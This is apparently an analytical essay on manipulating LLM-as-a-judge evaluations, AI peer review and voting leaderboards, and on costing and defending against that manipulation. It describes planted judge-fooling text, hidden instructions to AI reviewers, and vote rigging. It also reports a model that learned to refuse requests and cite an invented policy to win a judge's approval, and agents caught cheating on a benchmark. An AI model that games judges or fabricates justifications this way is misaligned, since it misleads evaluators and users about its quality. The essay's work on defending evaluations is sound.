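The judges in those experiments are old, and newer ones vary widely in how easily they are fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on ten empty answers, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". The judges were given the correct answer and only had to say whether the response matched it. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty answers 66.2% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 accepted them only 0.9% of the time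 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%, but on a set of open-domain questions, even o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, and found that planted text still raised scores by an average of 0.4 to 1.3 points, depending on the judge and the type of text. But an off-the-shelf detector from OpenAI caught all the planted text it was tested on, so obvious commands are a poor choice for a developer who expects the organiser to run such a check.

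A judge's resistance to attack depends on its instructions as well as its model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that changing the instructions alone can shift that resistance by up to 40 percentage points. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that standard attacks had little effect on PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service, but that no family of models resisted every attack.

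### Tuning answers to a judge's tastes

A developer can raise a judge's score without planted text by adding more of the features the judge already scores highly. Yang and colleagues automated this with a method that tries 25 edits to each answer. In each round, an algorithm picks one of eight kinds of edit, such as adding length, emoji or a more cheerful tone. A small language model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and the algorithm learns which edits raise the score.

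On AlpacaEval, the edits raised the average pairwise verdict from −0.83 to +0.27 on a scale from −1 (always loses) to +1 (always wins), equivalent to raising the win rate from about 9% to 63%. On Arena-Hard, where verdicts run from −2 to +2, the average rose from −1.00 to +0.55. Editing answers to 500 prompts this way would take 25,000 queries, with two per edit to cover both answer orders, and cost about $250, plus a little for the editing model.

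Not all of these gains come from style. One kind of edit cites an invented book, and another can add a fabricated note that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer full marks. Some of the gain is luck, because the method keeps the best of 25 noisy results, but luck can't explain all of it. With the same number of attempts, the full method changed the verdict in the contestant's favour on 69.5% of AlpacaEval's factual questions, while rewriting for fluency and clarity did so on 49.5%.

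The method also works only if the developer can see each prompt and edit each answer before submission. If the organisers run the model, the developer has to build the preferred style into it through training or a system prompt. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how much presentation affects a judge than of how many leaderboard places a developer would gain for $250.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by rewarding it for high scores from a judge that had learned to imitate the larger gpt-oss-120b. The model learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add an assessment that the refusal was correct. It did so even though the researchers had seen similar tricks in early trials and had added a rule against them to the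 judge's instructions.

The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model had a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Training took around 120 hours on 64 GPUs, which costs about $23,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Training the judge adds a few thousand dollars.

This is the strongest evidence here that a developer could buy a high rank, because the model writes its own answers to new prompts and they earn it a position on a table. The model would be a terrible product, and anyone who read a few of its answers would notice. The result also shows that ordinary training for a judge's approval can unintentionally lead a model to planted text. Plausible mistakes would be harder to spot. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models that learned to give convincing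 but wrong answers when trained against judges that had no reference answer.

A model can also benefit from resembling the judge. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers from all four. On average, a model received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. This advantage costs the developer nothing if the organiser happens to choose a related judge.

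Not every judge model favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while some older Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with newer judges, found no strong pattern of favouritism. An organiser would need to measure the bias of the judge it plans to use.

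### A dollar per paper in AI peer review

The clearest price for fooling a recent judge model comes from peer review, where some conferences now use language models to help assess papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tried to improve a paper's AI reviews by rewriting only the abstract. In each round, a language model wrote four new abstracts, a reviewer model assessed the paper six times with each, and the best abstract became the starting point for the next round. Five rounds produced 20 abstracts and 120 reviews, took about five minutes and cost about $1.

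The test used 80 rejected conference papers, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers. An attempt to raise a paper's rating succeeded if the average of eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. About 38% of papers met this standard, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected.

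The 38% success rate includes every paper for which any of three rewriting strategies worked, so reaching it may take three runs and about $3. With three attempts at a 5% significance test, up to 14% of papers could also succeed by chance. One strategy was to exaggerate the paper's contribution, so not all the new abstracts were faithful. On 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, the most effective strategy succeeded only 20% of the time with Gemini and 5% with GPT, perhaps because the papers were longer and the abstract was a smaller part of the text.

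An AI that rewrites a whole paper can add false content as well as polish. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined five AI-rewritten papers that had gained at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but in one paper the AI had added an experiment with invented results. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 such preprints.

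The study of abstracts shows that fairly recent judge models still respond to wording alone, and that testing a text on them costs about a cent per review. It doesn't show that $1 buys a higher leaderboard rank, because the reviewers gave scores instead of comparing papers, and Raina and colleagues found scoring much easier to manipulate. The dollar also went toward one text, while a leaderboard averages hundreds of answers. Doing the same for 500 answers would cost about $500 and require the prompts in advance. Both reviewers were small, cheap models, so a stronger judge might be harder to sway.

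### Several judges, or a different one

Planted text succeeds less often when several different models act as judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that adapts to the judge and succeeds up to 73.8% of the time against a single model. Committees of three, five and seven models cut that to 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%. But the attack succeeded only 25% to 46% of the time against single judges such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so one well-chosen judge may do about as well as three weaker ones. All of these models are now old. Asking the same judge several times is less useful, since Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that majority voting didn't reliably stop empty answers from fooling the judge.

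Changing the judge makes it less useful to test edits in advance. Yang and colleagues found that edits optimised for one judge often failed with another. Longer answers and italics raised scores with nearly all the judges, but special characters raised scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered them with o3-mini. Rewritten abstracts also succeeded less often with a different reviewer, though the successful ones gained about as much. An organiser would get the most protection by choosing the judge after submissions close, but this wouldn't have stopped Liu and colleagues' model, whose trick worked on a judge it had never been exposed to.

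Changing the judge also changes the scores of models whose developers did nothing to fool the old one. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score barely moved, but 38.3% of prompts had a different outcome. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered the score by about four points, while several neighbouring models were within two points of each other. The organiser would therefore have to score every model again.

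Changing only the judge's instructions is cheaper. Yang and colleagues' edits gained an average of 3.11 points on a nine-point scale, and choosing at random among three versions of the instructions cut that to 1.77. This is a worthwhile reduction for almost no money, but more than half of the gain remains.

### Filters and human checks

Filters work best against tricks that organisers already know about. The detector that caught all the planted text flagged none of Yang and colleagues' edited answers. Perplexity filters also reject too many honest submissions. At the best threshold Raina and colleagues report, the filter would catch about 85% of texts with a planted phrase but also flag about 23% of normal ones.

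Zhao, Liu and colleagues retrained a judge with 20,000 examples of empty answers added to its training data. This cut its acceptance of such answers to nearly zero without reducing its agreement with people on ordinary ones. The method also worked on empty phrases that weren't in the training data, but the researchers didn't test it on persuasive wording.

Style control, which Arena uses to adjust human votes, did almost nothing against the edits, lowering the average verdict on edited Arena-Hard answers only from 0.55 to 0.54. Having another model strip the style from every answer before judging worked much better. Scores for edited answers fell from 8.50 to 5.51 out of 9, almost level with the originals at 5.45. But the originals had scored 6.09 before their style was stripped, so this method may also remove formatting that makes an answer clearer.

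The table compares what some of these defences would cost on a leaderboard with 28 models and 500 prompts. It assumes an attacker who knows the prompts and tests 25 edits to each answer.

| Defence | Extra cost to the evaluator | Extra cost to the attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seven judges instead of one | $60 per model, or $1,680 in total | $1,500 |
| Three versions of the instructions | almost nothing | $500 |
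| A new judge for each edition | $280 per edition | $250 per edition, if the attacker can identify the judge in time |
| Removing style before judging | about $5 per model, or $140 in total | little, but most of the gain disappears |

Extra judges and new judges cost the attacker and the defender similar amounts, and none of these sums would deter a company that can train a competitive model. A defence is worth paying for mainly if it makes the attack fail or keeps the attacker from knowing whether the attack will work.

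Human spot checks are the obvious defence against planted text, although none of these studies measured how well they work on a leaderboard. If 10% of a model's answers contain planted text that is easy to spot, a person who reads 30 random answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one that contains it. At two minutes per answer, the check takes an hour per model.

Detecting a model that is merely tuned to the judge takes much longer, because the checker has to estimate how often people would prefer its answers. With 400 comparisons, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an inflation of 10 points would be clear but one of 3 points would not. Making those comparisons takes more than 13 hours per model, and careful people often disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two graduate-level researchers agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs.

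## Should leaderboards publish the cost of shifting each rank?

Leaderboards have no established standard for reporting how easily someone could change a rank. Researchers have proposed a few measures, and some organisers publish related information. Oyarhoseini and colleagues come closest to a figure that a leaderboard could print, with four scores that summarise how stable a dataset is. They suggest that organisers respond to a low score by reporting results more cautiously, collecting more votes where they are most needed, or delaying an update. The idea is recent, and also appears in a July 2026 master's thesis by Oyarhoseini (2026), *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. The scores describe a whole dataset, so they can't show whether one model's rank is easier to shift than another's.

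Other organisers publish evidence of cheating instead of its cost. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, lists every deliberate attempt to cheat that auditors found in the leaderboard runs they examined. Language models read every run, and people checked each finding against the commands the agent ran. The auditors counted an attempt only if the commands showed its purpose, and listed 11 borderline cases separately. The list shows how often agents tried to cheat, but not how much effort it would take to succeed.

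Some users want more information beside each score, though not necessarily the cost of shifting a rank. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, and seven asked for costs, meaning the price of running each model. The paper also recommends publishing confidence intervals and disclosing funding and voter demographics. A column for the cost of shifting a rank would need a clearer name than "cost", or many readers would take it for the price of using the model.

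### The margin of victory

Election researchers already have a measure much like the cost to shift. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. Suppose Alice gets 4,500 of 10,000 votes and Bob gets 3,500. Switching 500 votes from Alice to Bob, the equivalent of 500 flips on a leaderboard, would make them tie, so the margin is 500 votes, or 5%.

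Election officials use the margin to plan audits. In the United States, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the electronic records, and they can check fewer ballots when the margin is larger. *Toward Computing the Margin of Victory in Single Transferable Vote Elections* adds that the margin helps officials judge whether a mistake, such as losing a ballot box, puts the result in doubt. Western Australia had to repeat its 2013 Senate election after a recount found a discrepancy of 1,375 votes. When ballots are lost, officials need to know how many added votes would change the result. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) calculates this separately from how many votes would have to be changed.

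Australia's Senate elections show how to publish a margin when nobody can calculate the exact one. Voters rank the candidates, and changing one ballot can alter the order in which candidates drop out, so the smallest decisive change is very hard to find. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) uses software to search for small changes that would alter who wins a seat. It calls the smallest change it finds the "apparent margin", because a smaller one may exist.

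They published apparent margins for all eight contests in the 2022 election, from 0.24% of votes in Victoria (9,341 ballots) to 11% in the Northern Territory. They also published a second set of margins that left first preferences unchanged, because people count those by hand at polling places. In South Australia, this restriction raised the margin from 9,306 ballots to 12,558. In four contests, they found no way to change the result without altering first preferences.

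These margins are useful because officials can compare them with an error rate. Australian law requires them to check at least 5,000 paper ballots against the digital records. Suppose they checked 5,000 ballots in each state and found 30 errors each time. The error rate would be 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41% to 0.86%. The margin in New South Wales was 1.19%, which is above the interval, so errors probably didn't change the result there. Western Australia's was 0.77%, inside the interval, so officials should check more ballots. Victoria's was below the interval, so officials should investigate.

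Even in Victoria, the result could well be right, because random errors rarely all favour the same candidate. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) makes this point about close results such as Tasmania's in 2016, where the final margin was 71 votes out of 339,159.

Xia points out that bribery researchers study nearly the same calculation as auditors, but prefer it to be hard to do because that may deter a briber, while auditors want it to be easy. Auditors also have every vote, while a briber usually has only partial information. The vote-dropping studies are closer to an audit, and the rigging simulations are closer to bribery.

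The difficulty of the computation also depends on the exact goal. Xia shows that a computer can find the margin quickly under the Borda count, but Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest datasets to train on is NP-hard under the same rule. The margin only requires the current winner to lose to another model, whereas a developer has to put its own model ahead of every rival at once.

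### Which measure to print

The table compares measures that a leaderboard could adopt, using figures given earlier.

| Measure | Published example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest votes deleted or reversed | 2 deletions or 3 reversals to change the leader of Arena-55k | Whether anyone outside the site could make the changes |
| Votes and prompts an outsider must add | 696 votes and 45,000 prompts to lift Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first | The site's defences, and cheaper attacks |
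| Dollars | $440 for the same attack on an undefended site | How much the total depends on assumed prices |
| Instance-level robustness | 16 of 57 MMLU subjects for the median model, ranked by mean score | The cost and risk of gaming each dataset |
| Normalised first-place score | 0.001 for Arena-55k | Who the attacker is and which model gains |

For an arena, added votes and prompts are probably the most useful measures, because an outsider can add them. Deleted and reversed votes are better suited to an audit of whether mistakes in the existing data could have decided the result.

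Publishing the cost in dollars would let readers compare an arena with a benchmark suite, but a single total can hide a lot of guesswork. The same 45,000 prompts cost anywhere from $440 to $99,000, depending on the assumptions about defences.

For a benchmark suite, the number of datasets is easier to defend than a price. Gordienko and colleagues count every dataset equally because they want to measure the benchmark itself, regardless of what a particular developer would have to spend. Their general framework also lets each dataset have its own cost, so an organiser with good cost estimates could publish both the number and the price.

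### What the normalised scores hide

Oyarhoseini and colleagues calculate the first-place score by dividing the smallest number of changes that replaces the leader by the maximum number the search is allowed to make. In Arena-55k, a limit of 5% of the data allows 2,874 votes to be changed. Flipping three votes is enough to replace the leader, so the score is 3/2,874, or about 0.001. If the search finds no way to replace the leader, the score is 1.

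The other two scores measure what happens after a fixed number of changes. One divides the total uncertainty in the models' scores after the changes by the total before them. The other uses Kendall's τ, which compares the new ranking with the old one and is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. The combined score is the average of all three:

combined = (first place + uncertainty + whole ranking) / 3

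The next table gives the published scores, along with first-place scores recalculated from the paper's own flip counts and the 5% limit.

| Dataset | First place, published | First place, recalculated | Uncertainty | Whole ranking | Combined, published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena-55k, human votes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.656 |
| Arena, judge-model votes | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.656 |
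| MT-Bench, human votes | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.662 |
| Vision Arena | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.657 |
| WebDev Arena | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.579 | 0.782 | 0.455 |
| NBA basketball | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.659 |
| ATP tennis | 0.072 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.474 | 0.452 |

The published first-place score is 48 times as high for MT-Bench as for Arena-55k, but the combined scores differ by only about 1%. A buyer choosing the top model would care most about the first-place difference and couldn't see it in the combined scores. The tennis data has the highest first-place score of the seven datasets and the lowest combined score. Oyarhoseini and colleagues do say that the combined score is a coarse summary and shouldn't replace the three scores it is based on.

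The published first-place scores also need checking. Only the scores for Arena-55k and basketball match the recalculated ones. The other five are too low, and the published definition doesn't explain the difference. MT-Bench, for example, has 46 flips and a limit of about 168, so it should score 0.274, which would raise its combined score to 0.738.

An uncertainty score below 1 means that total uncertainty fell, which is what happens when someone adds well-chosen votes. Yet the paper treats a lower score as a sign of weakness. WebDev Arena's 0.579 lowers its combined score, even though by the formula it represents a 42% drop in uncertainty.

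The score also depends on the limits set on the number of changes. Raising the first-place limit from 5% to 10% would halve every score for which the search had already succeeded, even if the votes stayed the same. The paper's graphs of the whole ranking stop at 30 changes. If the score uses the same limit, the search can change at most 0.05% of Arena-55k but 0.9% of MT-Bench, so a large dataset gets a high score almost automatically. An organiser would do better to publish the number of changes instead, along with the size of the dataset.

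### An example entry

The entry below shows what an arena could publish. It uses results from Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulation of vote rigging, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, and doesn't describe Arena's current leaderboard.

| Field | Illustration only |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version |
| Rank | 5th, from 47,703 votes |
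| Score and confidence interval | Missing |
| Cheapest known shift by one place | 163 votes and 10,000 prompts, voting against the model in 4th |
| Cheapest known shift to first place | 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts, voting for the model |
| Assumed attacker | An outsider who recognises the chosen model with 95% accuracy and otherwise abstains |
| Defences counted | None |
| Estimated spending | About $440 for the detector, with free accounts and prompts |
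| Data and date | 1,670,250 votes up to 2024; results published in January 2025 |

In the simulation, lifting Claude from fifth to fourth by voting for it takes 322 votes and 18,000 prompts. Voting against GPT-4o mini, then fourth, achieves the same result with 163 votes, probably because that model had only 19,307 votes to begin with. A leaderboard that considered only votes for the target would therefore have published a figure about twice the lowest one in the same paper.

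Printing the cost between neighbouring models may make more sense than printing it beside each model, because the same figure would then cover both the lower model's rise and the upper model's fall.

Even the lower figures may not be the minimum. An attacker who votes in every battle can often save prompts, but the study gives no figures for Claude under that method. The published counts probably leave out votes the attacker casts by mistake.

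Adding defences to the entry requires account prices, some of which are now public. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index, launched in December 2025, that tracks the daily price of verifying fake accounts by text message on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan.

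If Arena required a phone number for each account and allowed 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need 100 accounts to lift Claude by one place, costing $26 at the US price or $493 at the Japanese price. Reaching first place would take 2,060 accounts, costing about $540 or $10,200. The attacker would buy numbers from the cheapest country the site accepted, so a phone check would add little to the cost unless the site restricted which numbers it allowed. Some purchases would also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

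Arena would also need separate entries for its smaller leaderboards, such as code and search. Fleisig and colleagues describe these as similar in size to their 100,000-vote dataset.

### Could the figure mislead readers?

Any attack that researchers have found gives only an upper limit on the true minimum, as with the Senate's apparent margins. A low figure is therefore a warning, but a high one may mean only that nobody has searched well enough. If WebDev Arena had printed Oyarhoseini and colleagues' count of 179 deletions, it would have overstated the difficulty about tenfold, since Huang, Shen and colleagues needed only 18. Organisers can partly address this by writing "no more than" before the figure and updating it when someone finds a lower one. Even with this label, readers may still take a large number as proof of safety.

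The figure also depends on the assumed attacker. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that a developer could save every answer its own model gives and check whether an arena's answer is among them. It could also hide a statistical pattern (a watermark) in the model's text. Either method could make the $440 detector unnecessary, though the developer would still have to wait for its model to appear. This is a good reason to print separate figures for an outsider and a developer, much as Blom and colleagues gave one margin with first preferences fixed and another without.

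An honest but close race will look fragile. For many voting rules, Xia proved that if voters act independently and follow the same pattern of preferences, the margin (the number of votes that would have to change to alter the winner) usually grows either in proportion to the number of votes or only with its square root. With two equally popular candidates, it grows with the square root, averaging about 40 after 10,000 votes and about 400 after a million. If one candidate had 51% support, the margins would be about 100 and 10,000.

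An arena could publish the number of flips needed to change the leader beside the number it would expect if the top two models were equally good. If the two numbers were similar, readers would know that the models were too close to call and that the small number of flips didn't mean the site was badly run. For two models that meet only each other, the expected number is about 0.4 times the square root of the number of battles. An arena with more models would need a simulation to estimate it, because votes on other models also affect the gap between the top two.

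### Could it help attackers or flatter operators?

Researchers have already had to decide whether to publish attacks. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's team on defences before publishing their method, and argue that publication adds little risk because other researchers had begun to describe similar problems. Fleisig and colleagues argue that making simple attacks widely known is better than waiting for people to use them in secret.

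A published cost would reveal much less than either paper, because it omits the method. It could still help someone choose a target. For example, a trader with money on an AI prediction market could look for the rank that takes the fewest votes to shift before the market settles. Organisers could reduce this risk by fixing known weaknesses first, publishing figures for an older set of votes, and using broad bands such as "under 1,000 votes". These precautions would also make the figure less useful to honest readers, especially near the top of the table, where ranks change often.

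As AI agents improve, attacks could become cheaper than the published costs suggest. Agents could write varied prompts, run many accounts and imitate ordinary voters. The Cambridge researchers say that generative AI already helps bots sound more human, and cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that held automated conversations. But none of these studies tracks the cost of one attack over several years, so we don't know how quickly it is falling or whether better defences are keeping up.

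Labour is the most obvious cost to cut. At a minute each, a person would need about 3,400 hours to submit 206,000 prompts, which would cost about $51,500 at an assumed $15 an hour. Software that could pass the site's checks would cost a small fraction of that. Organisers should therefore label each entry as assuming human or automated work and give it an expiry date. They could also recalculate it whenever they change a defence or a much more capable agent comes out.

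Operators have a reason to report high costs, especially when they sell services to the companies they rank, as Arena does. They could do so without inventing any numbers, by assuming that every defence works perfectly or that an attacker has to build a new detector for each prompt. The second assumption produced the $99,000 estimate, which is far too high now that newer detectors exist. Academic researchers have an incentive to report low costs, because showing that two votes can change a leaderboard attracts attention. The best protection against both biases is to publish the code, data and assumptions, and to let someone else calculate the costs.

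### Alternatives to a published cost

A rank range is the simplest alternative, and Arena already publishes one. It protects readers from treating a small lead as certain. But ordinary intervals are designed for a single look at the data, and organisers and readers usually check a leaderboard many times as results arrive. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. Over ten looks, the chance that at least one interval misses stays at 5% if the data doesn't change, but rises to about 40% if every look uses entirely new data.

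*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proposes ranges that remain valid however often someone checks and cover all the models at once. This would stop an organiser from ending a test when a lucky model appeared clearly ahead. The ranges would presumably have to be wider than ordinary ones, and they still account for chance, not false votes. A leaderboard could print them beside a cost to shift, but not instead of it.

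Outside audits would give better evidence of how well defences work. StratCom COE (2020), a NATO-accredited research centre, bought 337,768 fake engagements, such as likes and comments, to test social media companies. More than 98% stayed online and active. An arena could invite auditors to run a similar test, buying accounts and casting votes without warning the security team. The site would keep those votes out of the public ranking and count how many its filters had missed. This would measure the defences together on the live site, which none of the vote-rigging studies did.

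Auditors could also check a random sample of existing votes, as election officials do, but this works only if the margin is large enough. Three false votes could have decided the leader of Arena-55k. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, auditors would need to examine about 36,000 of the 57,477 votes. On MT-Bench, where changing the leader would take 46 flipped votes, examining about 210 of the 3,355 votes would be enough. An arena also has no equivalent of a paper ballot. Auditors can look at an account's history and timing, but the record of a single vote doesn't show whether the voter was honest.

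Delaying an update gives the site time to look for suspicious accounts and collect more votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested which extra battles would help most. Twelve well-chosen battles narrowed a model's confidence interval by an average of 0.17% to 0.72%, depending on the dataset, while twelve random ones narrowed it by 0.08% at most. Careful selection helps, but a site would need far more than twelve battles to separate two close models. Delays would also make honest users wait longer to find out how a new model compares.

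Readers can roughly judge from the scores alone which models are easy to move by strategic voting. Fleisig and colleagues found that the strongest predictor was the number of rivals within 50 points above a model. Together, the features they tested explained about 66% of the variation between models. A site could highlight crowded parts of the table without revealing anything an attacker couldn't already see.

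Disclosing every entry would address selective submission, which the cost of false votes does not measure. Arena already knows how many private variants each developer tested and how they scored, so disclosure would need no assumptions about attackers or prices. Developers would probably object to revealing unreleased models, but the site could publish the number of variants and their scores without naming the models.
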